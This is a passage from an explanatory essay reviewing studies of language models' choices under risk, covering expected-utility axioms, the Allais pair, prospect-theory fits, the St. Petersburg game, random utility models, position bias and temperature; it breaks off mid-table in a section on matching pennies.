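Expected utility allows any attitude to risk, but it rules out some choices. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's preferences between gambles fit expected utility if and only if they obey a few axioms. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) lists four. In the notation used here, $L\succeq M$ means that the agent likes gamble $L$ at least as much as gamble $M$, and $\alpha L+(1-\alpha)N$ is a mixture that gives $L$ with probability $\alpha$ and $N$ otherwise.

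- Completeness: for any two gambles, $L\succeq M$ or $M\succeq L$, or both.
- Transitivity: if $L\succeq M$ and $M\succeq N$, then $L\succeq N$.
- Continuity: if $L$ is better than $M$ and $M$ is better than $N$, some mixture of $L$ and $N$, with $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, is exactly as good as $M$.
- Independence: if the agent mixes $L$ and $M$ with the same third gamble $N$, using the same $\alpha$ above 0, it ranks the two mixtures the same way as it ranks $L$ and $M$ themselves.

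Independence means that whatever two gambles have in common shouldn't affect the choice between them. In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais showed how to test whether people violate it, using a pair of questions like this one.

| Question | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of $100, otherwise nothing | 34% chance of $96, otherwise nothing |
| 2 | 33% chance of $100, 66% chance of $96, 1% chance of nothing | $96 for certain |

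Question 2 is question 1 with a 66 percent chance of $96 added to both options. Many people choose A in question 1 and B in question 2. If we set the utility of nothing to zero, choosing A in question 1 requires

$$0.33\,u(100)>0.34\,u(96)$$

Choosing B in question 2 requires $u(96)>0.33\,u(100)+0.66\,u(96)$, which simplifies to

$$0.34\,u(96)>0.33\,u(100)$$

No single utility function can justify both answers, though either is reasonable by itself. A principal who wants the highest average payoff should choose A in both questions, and one with square-root utility should choose B in both. A tester who asks only one of the questions can't detect a violation, however many times they repeat that question.

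The pair also doesn't settle which axiom failed. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, points out that the philosopher Isaac Levi explained the same choices without giving up independence, by dropping the assumption that people can rank any two options. (The "independence of irrelevant alternatives", on which Buchanan and Foster's models did worst, is a different condition. It concerns whether adding a third option to the menu affects the choice between two others.)

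### Putting the axioms to language models

Tak and colleagues tested each axiom with questions that the models answered with A, B or "Indifferent". For completeness, they asked the same question, such as a choice between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, twice with the options in opposite orders. An undecided or changed answer counted as a violation. For transitivity, they asked the models to compare each pair among three options, and some of these comparisons were moral choices. For continuity, they offered a sure $20 or a gamble that paid either $30 or $10. They raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100 percent in steps of five percentage points and checked that the model switched only once.

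Models that reasoned in writing before answering obeyed the axioms more often, across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without this reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality, and that using them in economic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded".

Some of the tests are less demanding than the axioms they are named after. In the sample question for independence, the model is told to maximise its monetary gain and chooses between a 67 percent chance of $30 and a 67 percent chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The first gamble dominates the second, so someone who violates independence as in the Allais paradox would still answer correctly. A chooser who refuses every gamble until the chance of $30 reaches 100 percent would also pass the continuity test, although continuity rules out that preference. By contrast, a model that favours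 the first option listed fails the completeness test even if it can compare the options. Reasoning may therefore raise scores mostly by helping models compare payoffs correctly and stick to their answers.

Agents with different attitudes to risk can also obey the axioms. With reasoning on and no special instructions, the small model Qwen3-4B switched from the sure sum to the gamble almost exactly when the gamble's expected value exceeded that sum. When the researchers told it to act afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. Its axiom score fell only modestly, because always refusing to gamble is a fairly consistent policy.

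### Reasoning models and the average payoff

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States and with a hypothetical chooser who always maximises expected value. All faced the same three pairs of gambles. The last two columns show which option in each pair has the higher expected value and which has the higher square-root utility.

| Option A | Option B | Expected values | Expected value favours | Square root favours |
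|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 | A | B |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 and $3,500 | A | B |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 | B | B |

Each pair also had a version in which the chooser would lose the money instead of winning it. The researchers tested both orders of the options and three versions of the prompt, which asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a mathematical one. No prompt stated an objective, and the researchers ran each one ten times.

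The models fell into two groups. Among the best-known ones, the reasoning models' choices (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) correlated with the expected-value chooser's at 0.86 to 1, while the conversational models' choices (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) correlated at less than 0.5. People's choices correlated at only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people are known to depart from expected value.

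Ge and colleagues call the conversational models "significantly less rational", but part of the evidence depends on the benchmark. As the table shows, a principal with square-root utility would choose consistently and still disagree with the benchmark on two of the three pairs. In the first pair, the supposed mistake costs 36 cents on average.

The "frame consistency" measure has the same problem. It gives full marks for picking opposite options in the winning and losing versions of a pair, as someone who maximises expected value would. But a cautious person would take a sure gain of $3,500 over an 80 percent chance of winning $5,000, and a sure loss of $3,500 over an 80 percent chance of losing $5,000. This person scores zero on that pair, even though winning and losing $3,500 are different outcomes and not two descriptions of the same one.

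The effect of option order is better evidence about the models' rationality, because no attitude to risk can justify choosing a gamble for its place on the list. Swapping the options changed the conversational models' choices considerably but hardly changed the reasoning models' choices.

In another condition, the researchers left out the odds and listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. They call the resulting change in behaviour the description-history gap, the "DH gap" of the title. All the best-known models moved away from expected value, the conversational ones by far the most. A fair benchmark has to use the listed payoffs, not the hidden odds, because with 20 draws from each option in the first pair, the option with the higher expected value has the higher average payoff only about 54 percent of the time.

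To summarise the choices, Ge and colleagues fitted a version of prospect theory, the description of human choice that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. A gain of $x$ has the value $x^{\sigma}$, and a probability $p$ gets the weight

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

A $\sigma$ below 1 means the agent is cautious about gains, and a $\gamma$ below 1 means it gives small probabilities too much weight. The decision precision $\beta$, fitted separately for gains and losses, measures how strongly a difference in value between options changes the choice probabilities. The researchers limited $\beta$ to between 0.01, where choices are practically random, and 1,000.

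| Chooser | Stated odds: σ | γ | β for gains, losses | Past payoffs: σ | γ | β for gains, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1000, 802 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 460, 1000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 832, 711 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1000, 346 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.84 | 815, 857 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 147, 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 221, 244 | 1.07 | 0.98 | 4.8, 23 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.86 | 0.82 | 181, 149 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 11, 0.01 |
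| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.89 | 27, 42 | 1.57 | 0.82 | 2.6, 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 2.17 | 205, 0.01 | 1.53 | 0.74 | 0.01, 39 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 96, 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 7, 7 |

With stated odds, people and most models have similar values of $\sigma$ and $\gamma$, and the reasoning models stand out for their precision. A low $\beta$ doesn't necessarily mean that a model chooses at random, because a model that always picks the first option also picks each gamble 50 percent of the time across both orders.

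The values of $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ are very weak evidence of a model's attitude to risk, because three pairs of gambles are too few to determine them. GPT-5.1's $\sigma$ of 0.87 suggests caution, while the $\sigma$ of 1.33 and $\gamma$ of 1.16 for Olmo-3-32B-Think, an open reasoning model, suggest a fondness for risk. Yet both sets of values predict the same choice in all six questions with stated odds, which is the option with the higher expected value. When the researchers fitted a more standard version of prospect theory, the $\sigma$ for people fell from 0.87 to 0.04, with a similar quality of fit. They advise caution about the exact estimates. Helzner also points out that prospect theory describes how people choose, so fitting it doesn't measure how well anyone chooses.

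Comparing related models is more informative. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a precision of 57 for gains and 0.01 for losses, while the version trained for mathematics had 1,000 for gains and 403 for losses. Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is the main difference between the two groups. This may explain why reasoning models calculate an average when nobody has told them what the principal wants.

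### Sensible decisions from bad estimates

In all of these gambles, the tester supplies the odds. An agent doing real work usually has to estimate them, and if its estimates are wrong, it can choose consistently and still lose money.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. They chose the tasks so that a model could do half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. They ran 512 such series with models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, and switched reasoning off so that the models couldn't solve the task before estimating.

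Every model was overconfident, and stayed so after seeing its own failures. But Barkan and colleagues found that the decisions were approximately rational given the models' own estimates. At each level of accumulated profit, nearly all decisions were consistent with a threshold above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them.

Suppose a model's threshold is 70 percent, and it estimates an 80 percent chance of completing a contract when the real chance is 50 percent. By its own estimate, it will make 60 cents on average, so it should accept, but the actual average profit is zero. Expected utility takes the probabilities as given, so a test that uses the model's own estimates can't count this overestimate as a mistake.

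The threshold also reveals a utility function. At a profit of $w$, a model whose estimate equals its threshold $p$ should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

$$p\,u(w+1)+(1-p)\,u(w-1)=u(w)$$

If we set $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$, a threshold of 70 percent at zero profit gives $u(-1)=-2.33$, so losing the first dollar is more than twice as bad as winning it is good. The researchers checked that every model's utility rose with profit, as it should for a rational agent. But this check can't fail if the thresholds lie strictly between 0 and 1, because the equation rearranges to

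$$u(w+1)-u(w)=\frac{1-p}{p}\left[u(w)-u(w-1)\right]$$

and the right-hand side stays positive once one step is positive.

That leaves the threshold test as the real test, and it has two weaknesses. First, a model that accepts 95 percent of contracts will fit some threshold at least 95 percent of the time, even if it ignores its estimates. Second, the models gave their estimate and then their decision in the same reply, so they could match the decision to the number they had just written. Yamin and colleagues asked for probabilities separately in their medical study and found a looser fit.

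The assessment also changes if we judge the models by the prompt's stated goal of maximising profit. That goal implies accepting any contract with more than a 50 percent chance of success, but all the models behaved as if they were averse to risk. Declining a contract with an estimated 60 percent chance of success is consistent with a cautious utility function, but it conflicts with the stated goal. However, the prompt also told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, which may explain some of their caution.

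Too much caution can offset overconfidence. If a model's estimates of its chance of success are all 25 points too high, accepting only tasks it rates above 75 percent leads to the same decisions as accurate estimates with a threshold of 50 percent. Something like this happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over the nine contracts, it got no better at telling which tasks it could do, and its estimates fell only a little, but it accepted far fewer contracts and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Consistency alone would give a principal no reason to prefer either model.

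### The St. Petersburg game

In the St. Petersburg game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The prize doubles each time its probability halves, so each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value, and the total is infinite. People nevertheless offer only small amounts to play. Expected utility can explain this. To someone with square-root utility and no other money, the game is worth the same as a sure $5.83.

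*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 models, mostly with reasoning switched off, for the most they would pay. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 models gave a finite answer, and the median was $10, which looks like human caution.

Huang and colleagues then limited the game to 20 tosses, which lowers the expected value to $21. Now 26 of the 28 models bid that amount. They count this as evidence that the models weren't reasoning like people, who should bid less once the largest prizes are gone.

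Bidding more for the shortened game is also a mistake by any standard of rationality, assuming the bidder prefers more money, because the full game pays at least as much however the coin lands. The medians and counts above imply that at least 11 of the 28 models did this. As with the Allais pair, either bid could be reasonable on its own, so the mistake is visible only when the two are compared.

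Other changes to the prompt led many models to make bids that would probably lose money. When the prompt gave the model $10,000 and 100 plays at a fixed price, 13 of the 28 models bid $100 a play, the most they could afford. A player who did this would have less than a 3 percent chance of getting the $10,000 back. When the prompt gave the model either $100 or $10,000 and a single play, 13 models bid close to everything they had. A player who paid $10,000 for one play would have a 1 in 8,192 chance of coming out ahead. Maximizing expected value would justify these bids because the game's expected value is infinite, which is a good reason not to use expected value as the benchmark for this game.

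Adding "Imagine you are a human" to the prompt made the responses only somewhat more human-like. At a temperature of 0, the number of human-like response patterns rose from 13 to 27 out of 112, while 73 patterns stayed in the same category. The researchers based these categories on earlier literature and didn't give people the same prompts, so the categories are a rough guide to what people would do. The contradiction between the two bids doesn't depend on these categories.

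### Famous gambles and remembered answers

Textbooks discuss the St. Petersburg game and the Allais pair at length, including what people choose and what theory recommends. A model's training data may therefore include both the questions and the answers. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (2025) warns that models sometimes recall memorised content instead of reasoning, and that they may recognise an experiment and adapt their answers.

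Some of the written reasoning that Tak and colleagues published looks like this kind of recognition. When asked to choose between $20 and $30, Qwen3-8B wrote that the question was probably a test of whether it knew it couldn't receive money. It decided to answer "Indifferent" but then answered B, the $30. This answer was sensible, but it is hard to attribute to a preference.

Recall could raise or lower a score, since a model might repeat the theorist's answer or the typical person's. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B research reports on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The reports described it as a bias, with losses weighted 1.07 to 1.96 times as heavily as gains, depending on the report. The stronger the bias in the report, the more loss-averse the models' own choices were. However, the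 prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, which could reasonably be read as a request to follow the report. The reports were also in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that reports in the training data have the same effect.

The results from the shortened St. Petersburg game fit the recall explanation, because the original game has a familiar low answer, while the shortened one has a less familiar answer that a model can calculate. But a model with no memory of the puzzle might produce the same bids by following a simple rule, such as bidding the expected value if it is finite and a modest round number if it isn't. The bids show that the caution didn't carry over to a closely related game, but they don't show where it came from.

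New wording and numbers offer some protection against memorised answers. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, wrote scenarios that the models couldn't have seen in training, and also gave them the same decisions as bare mathematics. Payne still found human-like patterns and suggests that models pick them up from language itself, which would be different from remembering a particular experiment. But Tak and colleagues found that rewriting their scenarios to avoid memorised answers left more room for different interpretations.

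Slightly changing the numbers in a known question may not prevent a model from relying on a learned answer. Kahneman and Tversky offered people a choice between an 80 percent chance of 4,000 and a sure 3,000, and Ge and colleagues offered models a choice between an 80 percent chance of $5,000 and a sure $3,500. A model that had learned that people take the sure sum in such questions could choose it in both cases.

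A better alteration would change which answer is right. For someone with square-root utility, an 80 percent chance of $5,000 is worth a sure $3,200, so they should take the sure $3,500 but turn down a sure $2,000. A model that still takes the $2,000 may be repeating the familiar answer, or it may be more risk-averse than square-root utility implies. The tester can tell which by lowering the sure sum further, since even a very cautious chooser should switch to the gamble before the sum falls to a few cents.

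## Repeated draws, noise and the order of options

A model that takes a sure $50 over a gamble in one session may take the gamble in the next, given the same prompt. It may have no preference between the two, or only a weak one. To tell which, a tester needs to know how strong the preference is compared with the randomness in the output.

### From scores to random utility

Softmax is the name of the formula, given earlier, that turns a model's scores into the probability of each token. If A and B are the only letters with a real chance, and their scores are $u_A$ and $u_B$, it reduces to

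$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)/\tau}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. At a temperature of 1, a lead of 1 gives A a 73 percent chance, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95 percent chance.

Economists use the same formula for people. In a random utility model, each option has a fixed value plus a random shock, and the chooser picks whichever total is highest:

$$U_i=u_i+\tau\varepsilon_i$$

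Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule gives exactly the softmax probabilities if the shocks are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a shock below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$. For any given shock to option $i$, that expression gives the chance that each rival falls short. Multiplying these chances together and averaging over all possible shocks to $i$ gives

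$$P(i)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\varepsilon}\exp\left(-e^{-\varepsilon}\sum_j e^{(u_j-u_i)/\tau}\right)d\varepsilon=\frac{1}{\sum_j e^{(u_j-u_i)/\tau}}$$

which is the softmax formula with the top and bottom divided by $e^{u_i/\tau}$. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives the same result and notes that developers rely heavily on this formula when they train models on people's preferences.

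The proof holds for any scores, including those that produce nonsense text, so it doesn't show that a model's scores are preferences. To find out if they are, a tester has to check whether the scores behave like values when the menu of options changes.

Studies also differ in what the noise represents. For Buchanan and Foster, it is the randomness that the software adds when it draws a token. In the medical study by Yamin and colleagues, it represents any influences on a decision that the researchers didn't observe. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) argues that the random utility framework still applies at temperature 0, because the noise then represents unobserved differences between dilemmas. A noisy fit can therefore mean that a model changes its answer from run to run, or that it gives the same answer every time but the researcher's formula predicts its choices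 poorly.

### Decision precision

Suppose that a model's scores are its values $V$ multiplied by a constant $\kappa$, plus an amount that is the same for every option. The log of the odds of choosing A over B is then

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\frac{\kappa}{\tau}\,(V_A-V_B)$$

The multiplier $\kappa/\tau$ is the decision precision. A model with a precision near zero chooses almost at random even when it ranks the options correctly. Halving the temperature $\tau$ doubles the precision. If a company hides the temperature, researchers can estimate only the ratio from repeated choices, not $\kappa$ itself.

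Buchanan and Foster's options are portfolios with an expected return of $\mu$ percent and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ percent. They assume that a portfolio's value is

$$V=\mu-b\,(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$$

where $b$ measures dislike of risk. Value is therefore in percentage points of return, and with a precision of 1, one extra point multiplies the odds of choosing a portfolio by about 2.7.

### Twelve models and six indices

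Buchanan and Foster tested seven models with public weights and five available only through a company's interface. None reasoned before answering, and each gave its choice as a single letter at a temperature of 1. The researchers drew the portfolios from a grid of 170, with returns from 2 to 18 percent and standard deviations from 10 to 55 percent.

Each menu appeared twice, with the portfolios swapped between A and B the second time. Suppose A's score leads B's by 2 in the first version and by 1 in the second. Half the difference between the leads, 0.5, is the preference for the portfolio that was originally A. The remaining 1.5 of the first lead is a preference for whichever portfolio is listed first. Most of the indices use only the 0.5.

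- Completeness is the probability that the answer is one of the permitted letters.
- Reflexivity concerns menus where A and B are the same portfolio. The index is 1 if the model splits its probability evenly and 0 if it always picks the same letter.
- Monotonicity is the share of pairs with a dominated portfolio in which the better one is the likelier choice.
- Transitivity checks for cycles among three portfolios, compared two at a time.
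- Continuity uses a portfolio that changes step by step from worse than a reference portfolio to better. The model passes if its preference switches somewhere along the way.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives compares the odds of A against B before and after the tester adds a third portfolio that both dominate. If the log odds change by $D$, the index is $2/(1+e^{|D|})$, which is 1 when nothing changes.

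All twelve models scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. Completeness ranged from 0.758 to 1.000. The table gives the other three indices, along with the estimated precision and risk aversion.

| Model | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence | Precision | Risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.632 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.311 | 0.003 |
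| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.482 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.098 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.249 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.162 | 0.005 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.393 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 | 0.005 |
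| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.381 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.488 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.044 | 0.004 |

Cycles were rare. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the most, but the researchers estimated its probabilities from 25 replies to each menu, and a sample of that size can easily show the wrong option ahead when two are nearly tied.

Independence was much weaker. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 means that adding a worse third portfolio shifts the odds between the original two by a factor of about 15. This often makes no practical difference. For example, if the odds fall from 10,000 to 1 to about 670 to 1, the model still picks the same portfolio practically every time. Buchanan and Foster point out that the model's ranking stays fairly stable even though the strength of its preferences changes, so the instability shows only when two options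 are nearly tied.

The reflexivity and independence indices also give higher scores to models whose choices are closer to random. A model that picked letters at random would score 1.000 on both, because its odds would always be even. Llama 3.1 8B scores best on both and has by far the lowest precision. A tester could raise both indices by raising the temperature.

Precision doesn't fully explain the independence index, though. The researchers retrained Llama 3.1 8B to have almost no risk aversion, with target precisions of 1, 2 and 4, and the index was 0.948, 0.857 and 0.496, respectively. If higher precision had only magnified the same small inconsistency, the index at a target precision of 4 would have been about 0.8.

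### Every model is cautious, but how cautious depends on the wording

All twelve models were risk-averse, the most cautious nearly four times as much as the least. Suppose one portfolio returns 7 percent with a standard deviation of 15, and another returns 12 percent with a standard deviation of 30. The formula and the estimates imply that GPT-4o, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 would more often choose the safer portfolio, and the other eight models the riskier one. A client who doesn't state an attitude to risk would therefore get a different portfolio depending on the model.

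But the wording of the prompt could matter even more than the choice of model. When Buchanan and Foster replaced the full sentences with a compact list of the same figures, estimated risk aversion fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.0114 to 0.0043 for Ministral 3. Monotonicity stayed at 1.000 for every wording and every model they tested this way. At least for Llama, it is hard to interpret the original estimate as a stable attitude to risk, because a change of layout nearly eliminated it.

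Training can give a model a chosen level of risk aversion. The researchers trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B towards a risk aversion of 0.0001 and another towards 0.0045. On menus that the models hadn't seen in training, the estimates were 0.00009 and 0.00456. Reflexivity rose to about 0.99 in both versions, so a model doesn't have to prefer one letter. Transitivity fell to 0.958 in the more cautious version, which had cycles in 5 of 120 triads.

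### What a perfect monotonicity score conceals

The estimates of precision suggest how often a model with a perfect score might still pick the worse portfolio.

Take a portfolio with a return of 12 percent and a standard deviation of 20, and another with a return of 8 percent and a standard deviation of 25. The first dominates the second. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference in value is

$$4+0.009\times(689-544)\approx 5.3$$

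Multiplying by the precision of 0.039 gives a lead of 0.21 in log odds, so the model has a 45 percent chance of choosing the dominated portfolio. For Gemma 4, the lead is 6.8 and the chance is about 0.1 percent. Both models have a monotonicity score of 1.000.

The table shows the same calculation for six of the models at different temperatures. These percentages come from putting the published, rounded estimates into the formula. Buchanan and Foster don't report them.

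| Model | Temperature 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45% | 40% | 11% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 18% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 21% | 6% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 2% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0% |

The calculation is an extrapolation, because the researchers left dominated pairs out of the menus they used to estimate precision. A model might be more precise when one portfolio is better in both respects. On dominated pairs, the average lead across the seven models with public weights was 6.1, which would make mistakes very rare. But models as precise as Gemma 4 could account for most of that average, so we can infer little from it about Llama 3.1 8B.

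If the formula holds for dominated pairs, Llama sometimes chooses the worse option even when the gap is wide. The widest gap on the grid is between a return of 18 percent with a standard deviation of 10 and a return of 2 percent with a standard deviation of 55. Llama would still choose the latter option about 18 percent of the time.

An optimal-choice rate or average regret would show this. On the first pair, a 45 percent chance of giving up 4 points of return costs a client an average of 1.8 points a year and adds risk. A tester who has a model's choice probabilities should report the probability of choosing the dominated option, not only whether it is below one half.

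### When the order decides

Nine of the twelve models had a reflexivity score below 0.1, meaning that they nearly always chose the same letter when portfolios A and B were identical. As Buchanan and Foster write, this has "no economic consequence", because the client gets the same portfolio either way. But their appendix shows that the bias also affects choices between portfolios that differ.

For the seven models with public weights, the effect of order was measured by counting how often a model favoured the same position after the two portfolios swapped places. When it did, the order had decided the choice. Each model faced 180 pairs of each type.

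| Model | One portfolio dominates | Return against risk | Nearly equal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 4.4% | 35.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0% | 20.0% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 15.0% | 58.9% |
| All seven models | 0% | 14.0% | 42.0% |

A position bias does little harm to a model's own objective when the options score nearly the same on it, but the client may see a larger difference between them. Two portfolios that are equally good under the model's mild risk aversion can differ greatly for someone about to retire. In the middle column, the order of the options changed how much risk the client would take in about one choice in seven. Whoever arranges the menu could exploit this, as sellers could in the shopping experiments.

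The order of options may have some influence even where the result is zero, because the researchers counted whichever letter had the higher score as the choice. In the calculation for Llama 3.1 8B, adding its estimated bias towards the first position makes the chance of picking the dominated portfolio about 49 percent if it comes first and 41 percent if it comes second. The order wouldn't reverse the ranking, but it would cause more mistakes.

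Dividing the position bias by the precision converts it to percentage points of return. Being listed first had the same effect on Llama 3.1 8B's choices as about 4.5 extra points of return, and on Ministral 3's choices as 3.9 points. Gemma 4 slightly favoured the second position, by the equivalent of 0.4 points.

These are averages, and the bias varies between sets of menus, so a tester can't measure it on one set and subtract it from another. Qwen 3 8B favoured the first position on the menus designed for the main estimates, but the second on random menus from the same grid. Position seems to matter most when little else distinguishes the options, and the bias can be much stronger when the portfolios are identical. Qwen 3 14B's average lead for the first position was about 1.4 on the main menus, while its reflexivity score implies a lead of more than 7 for one letter over the other.

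*Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes similar evidence from multiple-choice tests. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found large changes in accuracy when they reordered the answers, and they suspect that models are most sensitive to order when unsure between their top two or three choices. Tamba tried every order of the answers on four models and could detect a position bias only when accuracy was between roughly 60 and 95 percent. A model that gets nearly everything right on an easy test may therefore have a position bias that the test can't detect.

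An option's position and its label can each affect a model's choice, so a careful test has to vary both. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that models' picks shift towards the start of the list as the menu grows, and that similar trends persist when the numbering is reversed. Buchanan and Foster found no meaningful difference when they replaced the labels A and B with random tokens. But in *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster found that the model Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, answering without reasoning, chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labelled Z than when it was labelled W.

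An average over both orders can also make a biased model look indifferent. A model that always takes the first text of a pair scores exactly 0.5, but reporting each order's results separately would reveal the bias. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined experiments in which models chose between two texts. Across 27 runs, the share of items decided by order ranged from 8 to 84 percent, with a median of 40 percent.

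### Answers that come after reasoning

A one-letter answer shows what a model chooses before it writes any reasoning. Buchanan and Foster describe this as the default preference of a model that answers directly. They leave open whether the preference would stay the same after longer reasoning, which many current agents do before they answer.

For those agents, the score of the final letter is no longer a good measure of value. The probability of choosing A is an average over all the lines of reasoning $z$ that the model might write:

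$$P(A)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(A\mid z)$$

Once the model has written "so B is better", the probability that it answers B may be close to 100 percent, even if half of its other attempts would have ended with A. The tester therefore has to run the whole process many times and count the answers.

In a small check, Buchanan and Foster asked four of the models to explain their reasoning before choosing. Precision rose for all four, most of all for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.039 to 0.182. But the position bias grew too. Llama's preference for the first position rose from 0.17 to 2.63, or from about 4.5 to 14 percentage points of return. Qwen 3 8B switched from favouring the first position to favouring the second. The researchers suggest that the written reasoning may justify the biased choice instead of correcting it.

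These were small models told to explain themselves, so the result may not apply to models trained to reason. In the gambling experiments by Ge and colleagues, swapping the options hardly changed the reasoning models' choices. Foster's newer study found that order affected reasoning models' choices mainly when the payoffs left them indifferent. *Bits or permutations?* also cites a comparison in which, when written answers and first-token probabilities disagreed, the written answers were less sensitive to order.

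### What temperature 0 hides

At temperature 0, a model that prefers an option 51 to 49 produces the same record as one that prefers it 99 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B would never choose the dominated portfolio in the example above, so it would look as reliable as Gemma 4. At temperature 1, it would sometimes choose that portfolio, which a principal relying on the temperature-0 result would not expect.

Temperature 0 can also make a model look worse. The model always picks its most probable answer at this setting, so a slight bias toward the first option decides every choice between options it otherwise rates equally. A tester who uses this setting can learn more by changing the order, labels and payoffs than by running the same prompt again.

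Higher temperatures show how strong a preference is, but they also add errors that may not occur in use. The most useful temperature for a test is the one the agent will run at. If the tester can read the scores the model assigns to the options, a single run is enough to calculate the probabilities at any temperature.

### Is it irrational to choose at random?

Random choice isn't always irrational. In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) propose a way to judge whether one individual's random choices are consistent. They count an option as acceptable if it is at least a fraction $\lambda$ as likely to be chosen as the most likely option in the same menu. For every $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, they check whether a single ranking could explain the acceptable options in every menu. The rationality index is the share of $\lambda$ values that pass this test.

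Suppose a model picks X over Y 80 percent of the time, Y over Z two-thirds of the time, and Z over X two-thirds of the time. If only the more likely option in each pair counts as acceptable, the choices form a cycle. If an option half as likely as the favourite also counts, Y and Z are both acceptable, as are Z and X, and the cycle disappears. For these pairs alone, the index is 0.5.

A chooser who picks every option with equal probability gets the highest possible score, because someone who is indifferent between all the options could sensibly choose that way. Picking at random is reasonable when the options are two equally good hotels, but it is a mistake when they are a sure £50 and a sure £40, and a consistency test like this one can't detect that mistake.

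Their work also shows that fitting a random utility model does not prove that an agent is rational. They imagine a politician who, each time an issue comes up, speaks as either a committed Republican or a committed socialist with equal probability. A random utility model with two sets of values describes this behavior perfectly, though few people would call the politician consistent.

The method is stricter than Buchanan and Foster's transitivity index in another way. Suppose a model picks X over Y and Y over Z 99 percent of the time each, but X over Z only 51 percent of the time. It passes their index, which depends only on which option in each pair is more likely to be chosen, but fails what Ok and Tserenjigmid call moderate stochastic transitivity, which requires the model to choose X over Z at least as often as the lower of the other two rates, here 99 percent.

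### When the right behaviour is random

In some tasks, a rational chooser has to be unpredictable. Foster tested this in *Do Language Models Mix?* with a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants their choices to match and the other wants them to differ. The table shows one set of payoffs, with Row's prize first.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
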